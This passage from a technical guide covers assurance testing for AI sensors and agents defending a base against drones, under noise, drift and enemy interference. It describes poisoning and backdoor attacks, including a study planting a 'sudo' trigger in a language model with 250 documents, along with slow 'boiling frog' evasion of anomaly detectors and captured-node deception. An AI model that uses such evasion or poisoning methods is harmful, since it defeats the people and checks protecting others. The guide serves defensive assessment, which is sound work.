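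A contract can only expose a conflict between assumptions that somebody has written down. If the launcher's designers took friendly marks for granted, their contract would not mention them and the check would pass. Contracts therefore work best after a hazard analysis, which is a way of finding the assumptions. The reasoning can also be circular. The agent may assume that the posts report their own health truthfully while the posts assume that the agent has kept intruders out, and then one intrusion defeats both guarantees.

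Learned components cause a further difficulty, since their guarantees are statistical and their most important assumption is that the data in use resemble the test data. Nobody can state that assumption precisely enough to prove it. Engineers can still combine the probabilities. If the contracts are sound, the system can violate S only when some component breaks its guarantee although its assumption holds, or when some assumption is false. Hence

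P(S fails) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n + P(some assumption is false),

where p_i is the chance that component i breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds. The inequality is valid even when failures are linked, whereas multiplying the error rates of two sensors is valid only if their errors are independent.

In an illustrative case, counted per flight of a friendly drone, four components with an error of 0.002 each contribute 0.008 to the bound. If the agent cuts the identification link on one flight in twenty, the last term is at least 0.05 and the bound is at least 0.058. Halving the error of every component lowers that figure only to 0.054, while a shield that prevents nine cuts in ten could lower it to 0.013, if no other assumption fails. An assessor using these figures would spend the next month's budget on the link rather than the classifiers.

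The last term is also the hardest to estimate. In peacetime a team can count how often links drop, but an enemy who learns which assumption matters will try to make it false, so the frequency recorded in trials is then a poor guide to the frequency in battle. An assessor can use contracts to identify which assumptions the enemy would most like to break, but not to estimate how likely the enemy is to succeed, because that depends on the strength of the defences around each assumption.

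## Measuring performance on noisy and changing data

Performance can fall even without enemy interference, such as when fog comes in, dust blocks a microphone, a radio drops packets, the unit moves from farmland to a town, or engineers shrink a model to fit a drone's processor. An assessor needs to know how much each of these reduces performance, and the people running the system need a way to notice when performance is falling.

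The easiest sensor fault to deal with is one where the sensor stops sending data. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on household sensors, distinguishes this from faults where the sensor sends wrong data: isolated outliers, spikes, a reading stuck at one value, heavy noise and slow drift. If the microphone in Post 3 stuck at a quiet level, for example, the post would no longer detect anything, but it would still count as in contact under the operating conditions because its signal would reach the base computer every second.

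Smoothing the readings is a common way to reduce noise, but it adds a delay. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) compared simulated ventilation controllers with one that had perfect information. Under changed conditions, a controller using raw readings made a different decision from the perfectly informed one 2.3 per cent of the time. A controller using filtered readings did so 5.8 per cent of the time, because the filter lagged as carbon dioxide crossed the limit.

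### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 1 track in 1,000 at the base is hostile. A model that labels every track harmless is 99.9 per cent accurate but misses every hostile one. Testers therefore count missed attack drones and false alarms separately, and do so for each condition. Research papers use "recall" for the share of real targets that a detector finds and "precision" for the share of its alarms that are right.

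| Condition (illustrative) | Share of test tracks | Attack drones missed | False alarms on harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Rain | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Fog | 2% | 55% | 12.5% |
| All together | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The detector misses more than half the attack drones in fog, although the bottom row looks respectable. The fog result is also the least certain because it rests on the fewest flights. Even if the detector missed nothing in ten foggy flights, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

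Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort tracks into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tracks:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of tracks in band b and n is the total. Suppose 1,000 tracks score about 0.9 and 75 per cent of those labels are right, while 3,000 tracks score about 0.6 and 58 per cent are right. The calibration error is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.05. That average conceals a gap of 0.15 among the high-scoring tracks, which are the ones the launcher picks from in saturation mode. An assessor should ask for the gap in that band by name.

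Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021) reported a framework from the Army's battlefield research alliance that was meant to calibrate a network, or match its certainty to its accuracy, but gave no measurements. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) notes that modern networks are often poorly calibrated and cites a standard repair called temperature scaling. Engineers divide the model's raw outputs by one number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to scores. With two labels, dividing by 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged. If the held-out data come only from clear days, the chosen number may be wrong in fog.

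A model can also abstain, which means giving no label when its best score is too low. If a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 tracks and abstains on 100 that include 40 of those errors, its error rate drops from 5 per cent to 1.1 per cent (10 in 900), but someone still has to deal with the other 100 tracks. Test reports should therefore give the abstention rate beside the error rate for each condition. A model that abstains on 3 per cent of tracks in clear air and 60 per cent in fog leaves the operator without help on most tracks when she can see least for herself.

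### Fog, darkness and compressed models

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied a problem close to the base's in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They added artificial fog at ten levels to public videos of drones filmed from the ground, then ran a detector trained only on clear images. Its recall fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 at the third-lightest level. Its mean average precision, a broader score that falls with missed targets, false alarms and badly placed boxes, dropped from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 in the thickest fog. About 70 per cent of that drop occurred by the third level. A trial with one clear day and one day of thick fog would miss the range of light haze in which the detector stops being usable.

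Training a second model on an even mix of clear and foggy images raised the score at the fifth level from 0.088 to 0.408, but lowered the score in clear air by 9.1 per cent. In the thickest fog, the second model still scored only 0.093. Whether the gain in fog is worth the loss in clear air depends largely on how often the site is foggy, which a base can look up.

The simulation was harsh in putting the thickest fog in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. At the highest fog level, the score was 0.022 with this fog and 0.114 with fog spread evenly across the picture. The simulation used no real distances, so nobody can relate its fog levels to the base's 2-kilometre visibility limit.

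Levy Birkental and colleagues quote earlier results for other conditions. On a more lenient version of the score, the same type of detector fell from 95.6 in clear conditions to 47.9 in torrential rain and 21.9 under heavy motion blur. They also describe a leading tracker that scored 67.69 per cent on one set of thermal drone videos and 35.92 per cent on another with busier city scenes and more tiny targets. A unit that moves from open country into a town might see a similar drop.

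Darkness can be worse than any of these. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three person detectors on aerial images under nine simulated conditions. They set each alarm threshold once, on clear images, and kept it fixed, as a unit in the field would have to. On one of the two data sets, the detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their recall in rain. In light equivalent to a dim dusk, every detector lost all of its recall on both data sets. In 300 real night images, 2 of 759 people were detected. An empty screen looks the same whether nobody is there or the model has failed, so the operator gets no warning.

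Their results also show that a plausible operating limit, such as a minimum image contrast, can be wrong. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to nearly the same level, but one detector had a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. A base that checked only contrast would treat the two as equally safe. Both authors are at a high school and the paper is a preprint, but they have released their code, so an assessor can rerun the tests. Training on milder darkness recovered 0.06 to 0.19 of recall in simulated dusk, but the gain did not carry over to the real night images. This is a good reason to be wary of robustness claims based only on simulated weather, including those for fog.

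Thermal cameras work without daylight, but fog and image noise can still make detectors perform worse. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared detector scored 65.5 out of 100 on the original images, 56.4 with simulated fog and 17.7 with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels.

Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy even on clean images. Quantisation, the usual method, stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) compressed five sizes of one detector and tested them on everyday photographs. On clean photographs, the 8-bit versions lost 3 to 7 points of mean average precision. Under moderate noise, the largest model lost 27 per cent of its clean score when uncompressed and 35 per cent when stored in 8 bits.

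*Recti-Q* (2026) reports that compressed models fall further behind the uncompressed originals as images get worse. Karimov and colleagues' figures show the same pattern for their largest model but not for their smallest, where the extra loss from compression shrank from about 5 points in light noise to about 1 in moderate noise. Testers therefore have to run the compressed model that will fly, because they cannot infer its performance from the laboratory version's. They should also check a supplier's reason for compressing. Karimov and colleagues say the 8-bit versions gained the most speed, but in their own timings the 16-bit versions were faster at every model size and lost almost no accuracy.

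### What a second sensor adds

The detector in the first table catches 95 per cent of attack drones and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless tracks. If 100 of 100,000 tracks are attack drones, it flags 95 of them and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. Therefore, 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5 per cent.

Rarity also changes what a score means. Developers often test on a collection in which half the recordings are of attack drones. If the model is perfectly calibrated on that collection, the odds are 4 to 1 that a recording scoring 0.8 is of an attack drone. At the base, the odds before the model runs are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score corresponds to odds of 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4 per cent.

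A second detector with the same error rates could help a great deal if the base raises an alarm only when both agree. How much it helps depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same tracks.

| Arrangement (illustrative, per 100,000 tracks) | Attack drones flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two, independent errors | 90 | 40 | 69% |
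| Two, linked only by the weather | 91 | 71 | 56% |
| Two, error correlation of 0.1 | 91 | 236 | 28% |
| Two, fully correlated errors | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that both flag the same harmless track is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. If the errors have correlation ρ, the chance is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is 0.02. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint false alarms nearly six times as common. The third row assumes that both detectors have the error rates in the weather table and are independent within each kind of weather. They still tend to fail on the same days, which alone lowers the figure from 69 to 56 per cent.

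Errors from a microphone and a camera may not be independent, even though the two measure different physical quantities. In the cut-link case, both of the base's models mislabelled the same returning drone. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, requires engineers to analyse whether redundant sensor channels are independent and to include any dependence in the statistical model. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example from security software in which two steps each fail 5 per cent of the time. They would fail together 0.25 per cent of the time if they were independent, but 1.67 per cent of the time with the measured correlation.

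Testers therefore need separate evidence that the detectors are independent, and the direct way to get it is to count the tracks that both get wrong. In 10,000 harmless tracks, two independent detectors would both raise a false alarm on about 4, while detectors with a correlation of 0.1 would do so on about 24. The tracks have to include bad weather, when shared errors are most likely. Testers also need a separate count for attack drones, because detectors whose false alarms are independent can still miss the same drones.

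More elaborate ways of combining sensors don't remove the problem. In Dempster-Shafer fusion, a popular rule, each sensor assigns part of its belief to the labels and the rest to uncertainty, and the rule multiplies the sensors' beliefs together. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) calls the original rule inappropriate when sources are dependent. The rule can also reduce uncertainty when sensors disagree. Suppose the post assigns 0.8 to "attack drone", the camera assigns 0.8 to "not an attack drone", and each assigns 0.2 to uncertainty. The rule gives 0.44 to each label and only 0.11 to uncertainty, less than either sensor assigned on its own.

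Golovchits and colleagues tested the rule on drone recordings that combined video, sound and radio signals, and it did no better than averaging the probabilities. A supplier who offers a sophisticated fusion rule should be able to show that it performs better than averaging.

### Old reports and busy processors

Even an accurate report describes the past. The age of information is the time since the newest received report was created. If that report was created at time u(t), the age at time t is t − u(t). This age grows steadily until a newer report arrives, then drops.

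If a post reports a position every second and each message takes half a second to arrive, the latest position received is between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds old. Its average age is 1 second, and an attack drone flies 40 metres in that time. If the radio loses a share ℓ of the messages at random, the average age is D + T(1 + ℓ) / (2(1 − ℓ)), where D is the delay and T is the interval between reports. Losing half the messages doubles the average age to 2 seconds, in which the drone flies 80 metres.

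In practice, lost messages tend to come in runs. If each message had an independent one-in-two chance of getting through, ten in a row would fail only about one time in a thousand, and a friendly drone would seldom lose its 10-second mark. But a drone behind a hill loses every message until it comes out again. Testers should therefore report the longest gaps as well as the average age.

Sending reports more often can make them older when they arrive. If a channel carries ten reports a second and six posts each send two a second, a queue builds up, and after a minute the reports leaving it are 10 seconds old. Discarding old reports in favour of new ones usually works better than sending everything in order. Purdue University's *Assured Autonomy Innovation Institute* (2021) lists a paper by Zou, Chiang and colleagues on minimising the age of information across several different kinds of channel.

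Data also age while a processor works on them, and a small computer often has other jobs to do. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *ApproxDet*, showed how much this matters on an embedded board. A fixed video detector took about 64 milliseconds a frame when it had the graphics processor to itself, and went over its 100-millisecond limit when other programs competed for it. ApproxDet instead changes five settings as it runs:

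- how many frames pass between full detections, with a cheaper tracker following objects in the meantime
- the size of the image
- the number of regions it examines
- the type of tracker
- the resolution the tracker uses

ApproxDet's scheduler estimates the speed and accuracy of the possible combinations under the current load, then picks the most accurate one that should meet the deadline. With half the graphics processor taken up, no more than 5 per cent of ApproxDet's results were late, and its accuracy fell by about 2 points. A fixed system with an 80-millisecond limit was late 18.3 per cent of the time.

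Two of the findings still matter for testing, although detectors and chips have improved since 2020. Accuracy depended on the load, so a table of error rates by condition needs a row for a busy processor. The delay also jumped when a demanding program started and stayed high until the scheduler reacted. In one test, it jumped by more than the fixed system's delay did. On the base, the load would jump when several drones arrived together, so results could be late when they were needed quickly.

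### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of labels, such as "attack drone or bird", and guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. It works with any model and needs no retraining.

1. Engineers set aside n labelled recordings that the model did not train on. For each one they compute s, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the true label.
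2. They choose an acceptable error rate α and put the values of s in order. The threshold q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new recording, the set contains every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

With 999 recordings and α = 0.05, q is the 950th value. If that is 0.85, the set contains every label that scores at least 0.15. The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

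If the new recording comes from the same source as the other 999, its s is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the order, so it falls within the first 950 with a probability of at least 0.95. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces sets too large to be useful.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the recordings would be just as probable in any other order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose that in fog 40 per cent of recordings have an s above 0.85. The set then omits the true label 40 per cent of the time, although the documented rate is still 5 per cent. This higher error rate may not show up as larger sets, because a model that is confidently wrong produces a small set. Engineers can reweight the set-aside recordings to resemble the new conditions, or adjust the threshold as errors come to light.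 Reweighting requires knowing how the data have changed, and adjusting the threshold requires true labels soon after the event.

The guarantee is also only an average over all tracks. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a system could leave "attack drone" out of the set for every hostile track and still meet a 95 per cent guarantee. A separate threshold for attack drones fixes this, but a 1 per cent error rate then requires at least 99 recordings of them. Consecutive frames from one flight are so alike that they hardly count as separate recordings.

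Correlated errors can make sets less useful even when coverage holds. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examined a related kind of set, which lists the possible states of a scene. Wrongly treating perception errors as independent increased the set's size by a factor of up to 4.6.

### Detecting a shift and tracing it to a sensor

Standard drift detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises. *TRACE* (2026) points out that these detectors need a continuous stream of true labels. The base rarely has one, because nobody checks whether each distant sound was a bird. It can still compare recent sensor readings with older ones, which shows whether the data have changed but not whether the model now makes more mistakes.

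Repairing the fault also requires knowing which sensor caused the change. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, work they first presented in 2020, set out this problem with military sensor networks in mind. Checking each sensor's readings in isolation is too weak. If Post 3 starts replaying yesterday's data, through a fault or because somebody has tampered with it, its readings have the same average and spread as always. They no longer fit what the other posts are picking up. The test therefore asks, for each sensor j, whether

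q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j),

where x_j is the sensor's reading, x_−j stands for the readings of all the others, p is the earlier distribution and q the recent one.

To avoid running a slow, separate test for every sensor, Kulinski and colleagues fit one statistical model to the old readings and one to the new. They then compute how steeply the logarithm of each model's probability changes as each reading changes. One calculation covers every sensor because these slopes are the same for the joint distribution as for the conditional one: log p(x_j | x_−j) equals log p(x) minus a term that does not depend on x_j. The test statistic for each sensor is the average squared difference between its old and new slopes. The researchers set the limit by repeatedly mixing the two sets of readings at random and measuring the differences that arise by chance. If any sensor exceeds the limit, they name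 the one with the largest statistic.

They tried this on 25 simulated sensors, replacing one sensor's readings with values that looked normal by themselves. The results depended on mutual information, a measure of how much the other sensors' readings reveal about that sensor's. At 0.2, the highest level they tested, precision was 0.93 and recall was 0.96. At 0.01, precision fell to 0.61 and recall to 0.13. Testing each sensor in isolation found almost nothing at any level. The base could therefore use this method to check posts with overlapping coverage, but not a post that watches a valley alone.

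Speed also traded off against precision. With three sensors compromised, short windows of recent data mostly gave better detection, but longer windows were usually better for identifying which sensors were affected.

The test performed much worse on real data. On household energy readings, gas-sensor readings and Covid-19 deaths, the original test always reported a shift, because such data change over time naturally. When the researchers set the limit to allow for this natural change, the test detected 9 per cent of the planted shifts in the energy data, 2 per cent in the gas data and none in the Covid-19 data. After they shuffled the readings to remove the effect of time, detection rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Battlefield conditions also change over time, with day and night, changing wind and irregular traffic, so the results on unshuffled data are the better guide to how the test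 would perform there.

Later methods are faster and more accurate on benchmarks. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) introduced DataFix, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new and removes the measurements that best distinguish them until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1,350 data sets with artificial shifts, so it can examine new data without retraining. The network averaged 0.894 on a score that combines precision and recall, and ran about 36 times faster than DataFix. It outperformed the methods of Kulinski and colleagues even though those methods were given the number of shifted measurements, but it missed very small shifts.

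The newer network still assumes that, apart from the corrupted measurements, the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Natural drift and fog that affects every post at once both violate that assumption. Faults can also cluster. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which covers networks of weather stations, checks each sensor against the ones most similar to it and illustrates the problem with a group of broken sensors close together. If the same storm damages Posts 3 and 4, their readings may match and make a working Post 5 look faulty.

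## Protecting the system from data planted by an enemy

An enemy can deliberately cause many of the faults described in the previous section, and can choose which sensor to target, where and when. Error rates measured in ordinary weather therefore poorly predict performance under attack. An assessor needs to know which attacks the system can withstand, and that depends on what the attacker can do.

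### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes the attacker against whom an assurance claim is supposed to hold. Without one, nobody can test a claim such as "robust to adversarial attack", because the attacker could be anyone from an amateur with a loudspeaker to a state that has bribed the supplier. The threat model should include the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place.

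*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), written for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations, distinguishes three goals an attacker may have: to make a model label something malicious as harmless, to make it raise so many false alarms that its valid output is lost, or to cause a particular mistake that triggers a reaction useful to the attacker. As an example of the third goal, an enemy who could make a surveillance drone's traffic resemble data theft could deliberately cause the cut-link case.

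Testers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker can only try inputs and watch the outputs. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, adds a hidden-box level, apparently for attackers who cannot query the system at all. SABER is DARPA's programme for attacking military AI under realistic conditions. All six posts on the base run the same model, so an enemy who carries off one post can study the parameters of all six, even though the operating conditions limit the enemy to controlling one.

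In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identifies eight points where an attacker can interfere. Five affect the data or the model before use: the surroundings in which sensors collect training data, the sensors themselves, the feed from sensor to database, the database, and the model. At the other three, the attacker degrades the live data feed, probes the finished model to extract information, or places a trigger or a misleading patch in the scene. Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. Shipp and colleagues made the same complaint in 2020.

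The base's threat model might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

- Goal: get one attack drone past the launcher, or make the launcher fire at a friendly drone.
- Knowledge: white-box for the post model, black-box for the camera model, none for the network-defence agent.
- Access: the messages of one post, one radio band, and anything the enemy can fly or play outside the fence.
- Budget: twenty decoys and six weeks of preparation, with as many attempts as the decoys allow.
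- Stage: during use, and while the posts collect recordings for the next retraining.

An assessor can compare each test report with this list. If the testers assumed that the attacker did not know the post model, their result does not support a claim about an enemy who does.

### How false data gets in

Suppliers sometimes use "adversarial attack" for five different things. They need separate defences, because each passes different checks.

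| Method | What the enemy changes | Example at the base | Check that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The data or updates from which a model learns | Staged flights near the posts enter the next training set | The retrained model scores well on clean recordings |
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | Markings on an attack drone lead the camera model to label it a bird | The image is sharp and genuine |
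| Signal spoofing | A signal that a receiver accepts as true | False satellite positions make a surveillance drone report the wrong place | The drone's own message is authentic |
| Physical decoy | The objects in the scene | A cheap aircraft with a real motor draws an interceptor | The sensors correctly detect an aircraft |
| Captured node | The messages of a device on the network | Post 3 sends invented detections | The post's credentials are valid |

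Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Tests on clean data seldom reveal it because they lack the trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size. The trigger was "sudo", and it made the model produce gibberish. The base's model for labelling drone sounds learns from different data, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to it. But the study is still a reason not to be reassured when a supplier argues that an enemy could corrupt only a tiny percentage of the training data, since the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share.

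An enemy can gradually corrupt a model that keeps learning from live data. Shipp and colleagues describe the "boiling frog" attack on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. If a detector flags traffic above 1.3 times last week's level and then treats the new level as normal, an attacker can increase traffic by 25 per cent a week without raising an alarm. After ten weeks, traffic would be 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times its original level. A second limit, fixed at twice the level in a trusted period, would trigger an alarm in the fourth week. It could also trigger false alarms when traffic grows for legitimate reasons, such as an increase in the base's staff.

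An enemy can disrupt a model trained by reinforcement learning by feeding it false observations or by behaving in unfamiliar ways. Shipp and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulated contest in which one learned player fell over in unusual ways and its opponent stopped functioning properly. The opponent's sensors and software were intact, but its training had never included such behaviour. The base's network-defence agent, which also learned in a simulator, may have the same weakness.

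### Data provenance

Provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from and who has handled it since. Shipp and colleagues call for attention to the chain of custody of both data and labels. At the base, each post could sign its recordings with a cryptographic key, the database could log every change, and each label could include the name of the person who assigned it. If engineers later learned that the enemy had controlled Post 3 during May, they could remove its May recordings and retrain the system.

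These records protect data after collection, but they cannot show whether the enemy staged the scene. If the enemy flies harmless aircraft with attack-drone motors past the fence every evening for a month, sensor posts that have not been tampered with will sign true recordings of them, and honest staff will label them harmless. A model trained on this data may then label a real attack drone harmless. An enemy who captures a post can also use its real key to sign false recordings.

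Engineers can partly make up for this by training extra versions of the model, each without the recordings from one post or one month. If leaving out Post 3 changes the miss rate on attack drones much more than leaving out any other post, somebody should listen to its recordings. The change may have an innocent cause, such as Post 3 being the only post that faces a road. This method also won't reveal a backdoor unless the test set contains the trigger.

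### Adversarial training and the best possible score

Ordinary training reduces a model's average error on the recordings as they are. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x̃), y), where the maximum is over all x̃ in N(x).

Here N(x) is the set of altered versions of recording x that the attacker could produce. At each step, the training program searches N(x) for the version that causes the largest error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

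The defence depends on which changes engineers include in N(x). If they include only tiny changes to each pixel, the model learns to withstand those but may still fail when the enemy paints the wings. The defence's success also depends on the type of data. Shipp and colleagues report that most defences that work well on images and spam have had limited success in network defence, so good results for the camera model would be weak evidence that the network-defence agent is protected.

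Training cannot remove every error. If an attacker can alter a recording of an attack drone and a recording of a bird until the two are identical, any model must give both the same output, so it cannot label both correctly. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) used this fact to calculate the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve. Prateek Mittal of the SCRAMBLE project is a co-author.

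They treat each labelled example as a point in a graph and join two points of different classes when the attacker could make them coincide. If q_u and q_v are the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the true labels of two joined examples in the worst case, then

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

The bound is the smallest average of −log q that satisfies all these constraints. Take four equally common recordings, two of drones and two of birds, with one drone joined to one bird. The unjoined recordings can each have q = 1, and the loss is lowest when the joined ones each have q = 0.5. The lowest loss is therefore (2 × 0.693) / 4, or about 0.35, and any classifier that must choose one label will fail on at least one recording in four. A stronger attacker can join more recordings. If each drone is joined to a different bird, the lowest loss rises to 0.693, which is what a model gets by giving every label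 a probability of one half.

On three standard datasets of small images, Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust training came close to the bound without reaching it, and that the gap widened as the attacker was allowed larger changes. The gap was much larger in the number of errors than in the loss that training reduces. A developer could use this kind of comparison to decide whether to continue training. Better training may help if a model is far above its bound, but improving a model already near it requires a better sensor or a weaker attacker. The bound applies to two classes, a given set of examples and a given N(x), so an unrealistic threat model makes the bound unrealistic too.

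### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof that it has worked, because a cleverer search may find an alteration that the training program missed. Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee, though a narrow one. Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, and output the label that the model chooses most often. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

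g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + δ) = c), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where f is the original model, σ is the strength of the noise, and N(0, σ²I) means independent bell-curve noise on every pixel. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the label cannot change as long as the total alteration to the input is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

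The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the same formula and describes R as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that would change the label. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

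The guarantee works because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If 99 per cent of the copies receive the same label, a small shift cannot relabel enough of them to change the most common label. Stronger noise makes R larger for the same probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p_A to 0.85 and raises p_B to 0.15, R falls to about 1.04.

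Engineers cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. The method abstains when the lower estimate of p_A does not exceed one half. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, sampling error limits the radius to about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The base has 2 seconds to label an image and merge the result, so engineers could certify test images in a laboratory but probably not every track during an attack.

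The distance between the original and altered images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all their colour values. If each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the radius of 1.16. Camouflage that covers a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and shifts each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 is a change of √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17, roughly fifteen times the radius.

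Decoys cause a more basic problem, because the certificate covers only whether small changes to an image can alter its label, not whether the label is correct. A foam aircraft that looks like an attack drone can be certified as "attack drone", and a well-camouflaged attack drone can be certified as "bird". An assurance case can cite the certificate as evidence of protection against small digital changes, such as those an intruder might make on the link between camera and model, but it needs other evidence of protection against decoys, camouflage and other physical deception.

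### Checking cyber signals against physical ones

An enemy can fake a message more easily than the physical effects that should accompany it. If an aircraft is 700 metres farther from Post 4 than from Post 3, its sound reaches Post 4 about two seconds later, so the base computer can check whether a detection at Post 3 is followed by one at Post 4 after the right delay. A captured post can report a false detection, but it cannot make the other posts detect engine noise. Similarly, when a drone reports its position and identification code by radio, the computer can check whether the posts detect the sound of a drone there.

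Like the shift test, the check works only where sensors overlap. A decoy with a real motor passes it because an aircraft is there. The check also needs a correct starting point, and the navigation filter in the convoy experiment no longer had one after the attacker corrupted its estimate.

A disagreement between sources does not show which one is false or whether anyone is attacking. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which summarises a study of five scenarios for the British Foreign Office, warns that the difficulty of telling an attack from an ordinary malfunction could lead to miscalculation. The study also recommends fallback options and recovery plans. Uncertainty about the cause is a reason for the base to choose a response that is acceptable either way, such as locking off saturation mode and showing the operator both versions. An enemy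 who learns this rule can cause a disagreement to disable saturation mode before a mass attack, so the threat model should include that goal.

### Combining reports when some may be false

Suppose all six posts estimate the height of the same aircraft. Five honest posts report 398, 402, 405, 410 and 415 metres, and a captured one reports 900. The mean is 488 metres, higher than any honest report. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 407.5 metres. The median is the simplest example of robust aggregation, which means combining reports in a way that limits the influence of a few false ones.

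Whatever number the captured post reported, the median would still lie between 403.5 and 407.5 metres. That protection ends when half the reports are false. With three genuine reports of 398, 402 and 405 metres and three false ones of 900, the median is 652.5 metres, no better than the mean of about 651.

| Reports (metres) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 398, 402, 405, 410, 415 and one false report of 900 | 488 | 407.5 |
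| 398, 402, 405, 410 and two false reports of 900 | 569 | 407.5 |
| 398, 402, 405 and three false reports of 900 | 651 | 652.5 |

Another common method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest report and the lowest and averages the rest. With one false report it gives 408 metres. With two it gives 529 metres, because it discards only one of them. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance, from the threat model, how many false reports to allow for.

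Robust aggregation also assumes that honest reports resemble each other. If an attack drone approaches low behind a hill and only Post 3 hears it, five honest posts report nothing, and a majority rule would discard the one correct report. The base could turn a camera in response to a single post's detection but require agreement before the launcher recommends firing. That limits the harm a captured post can do without ignoring an attack from one side.

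So far one trusted computer has collected all the reports. If the enemy captures that computer, the median is useless. The posts could instead agree among themselves, but then a captured post can send 410 to one neighbour and 900 to another. A classical result from the early 1980s, known as the Byzantine generals problem, shows that agreement in the presence of f traitors requires at least

n = 3f + 1

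nodes, when messages carry no unforgeable signatures. Three nodes cannot cope with one traitor. If Post 1 receives "410" from Post 2, while Post 3 claims that Post 2 told it "900", then Post 1 cannot tell which of the two is lying. With a fourth node, the honest nodes can exchange what they heard and take a majority.

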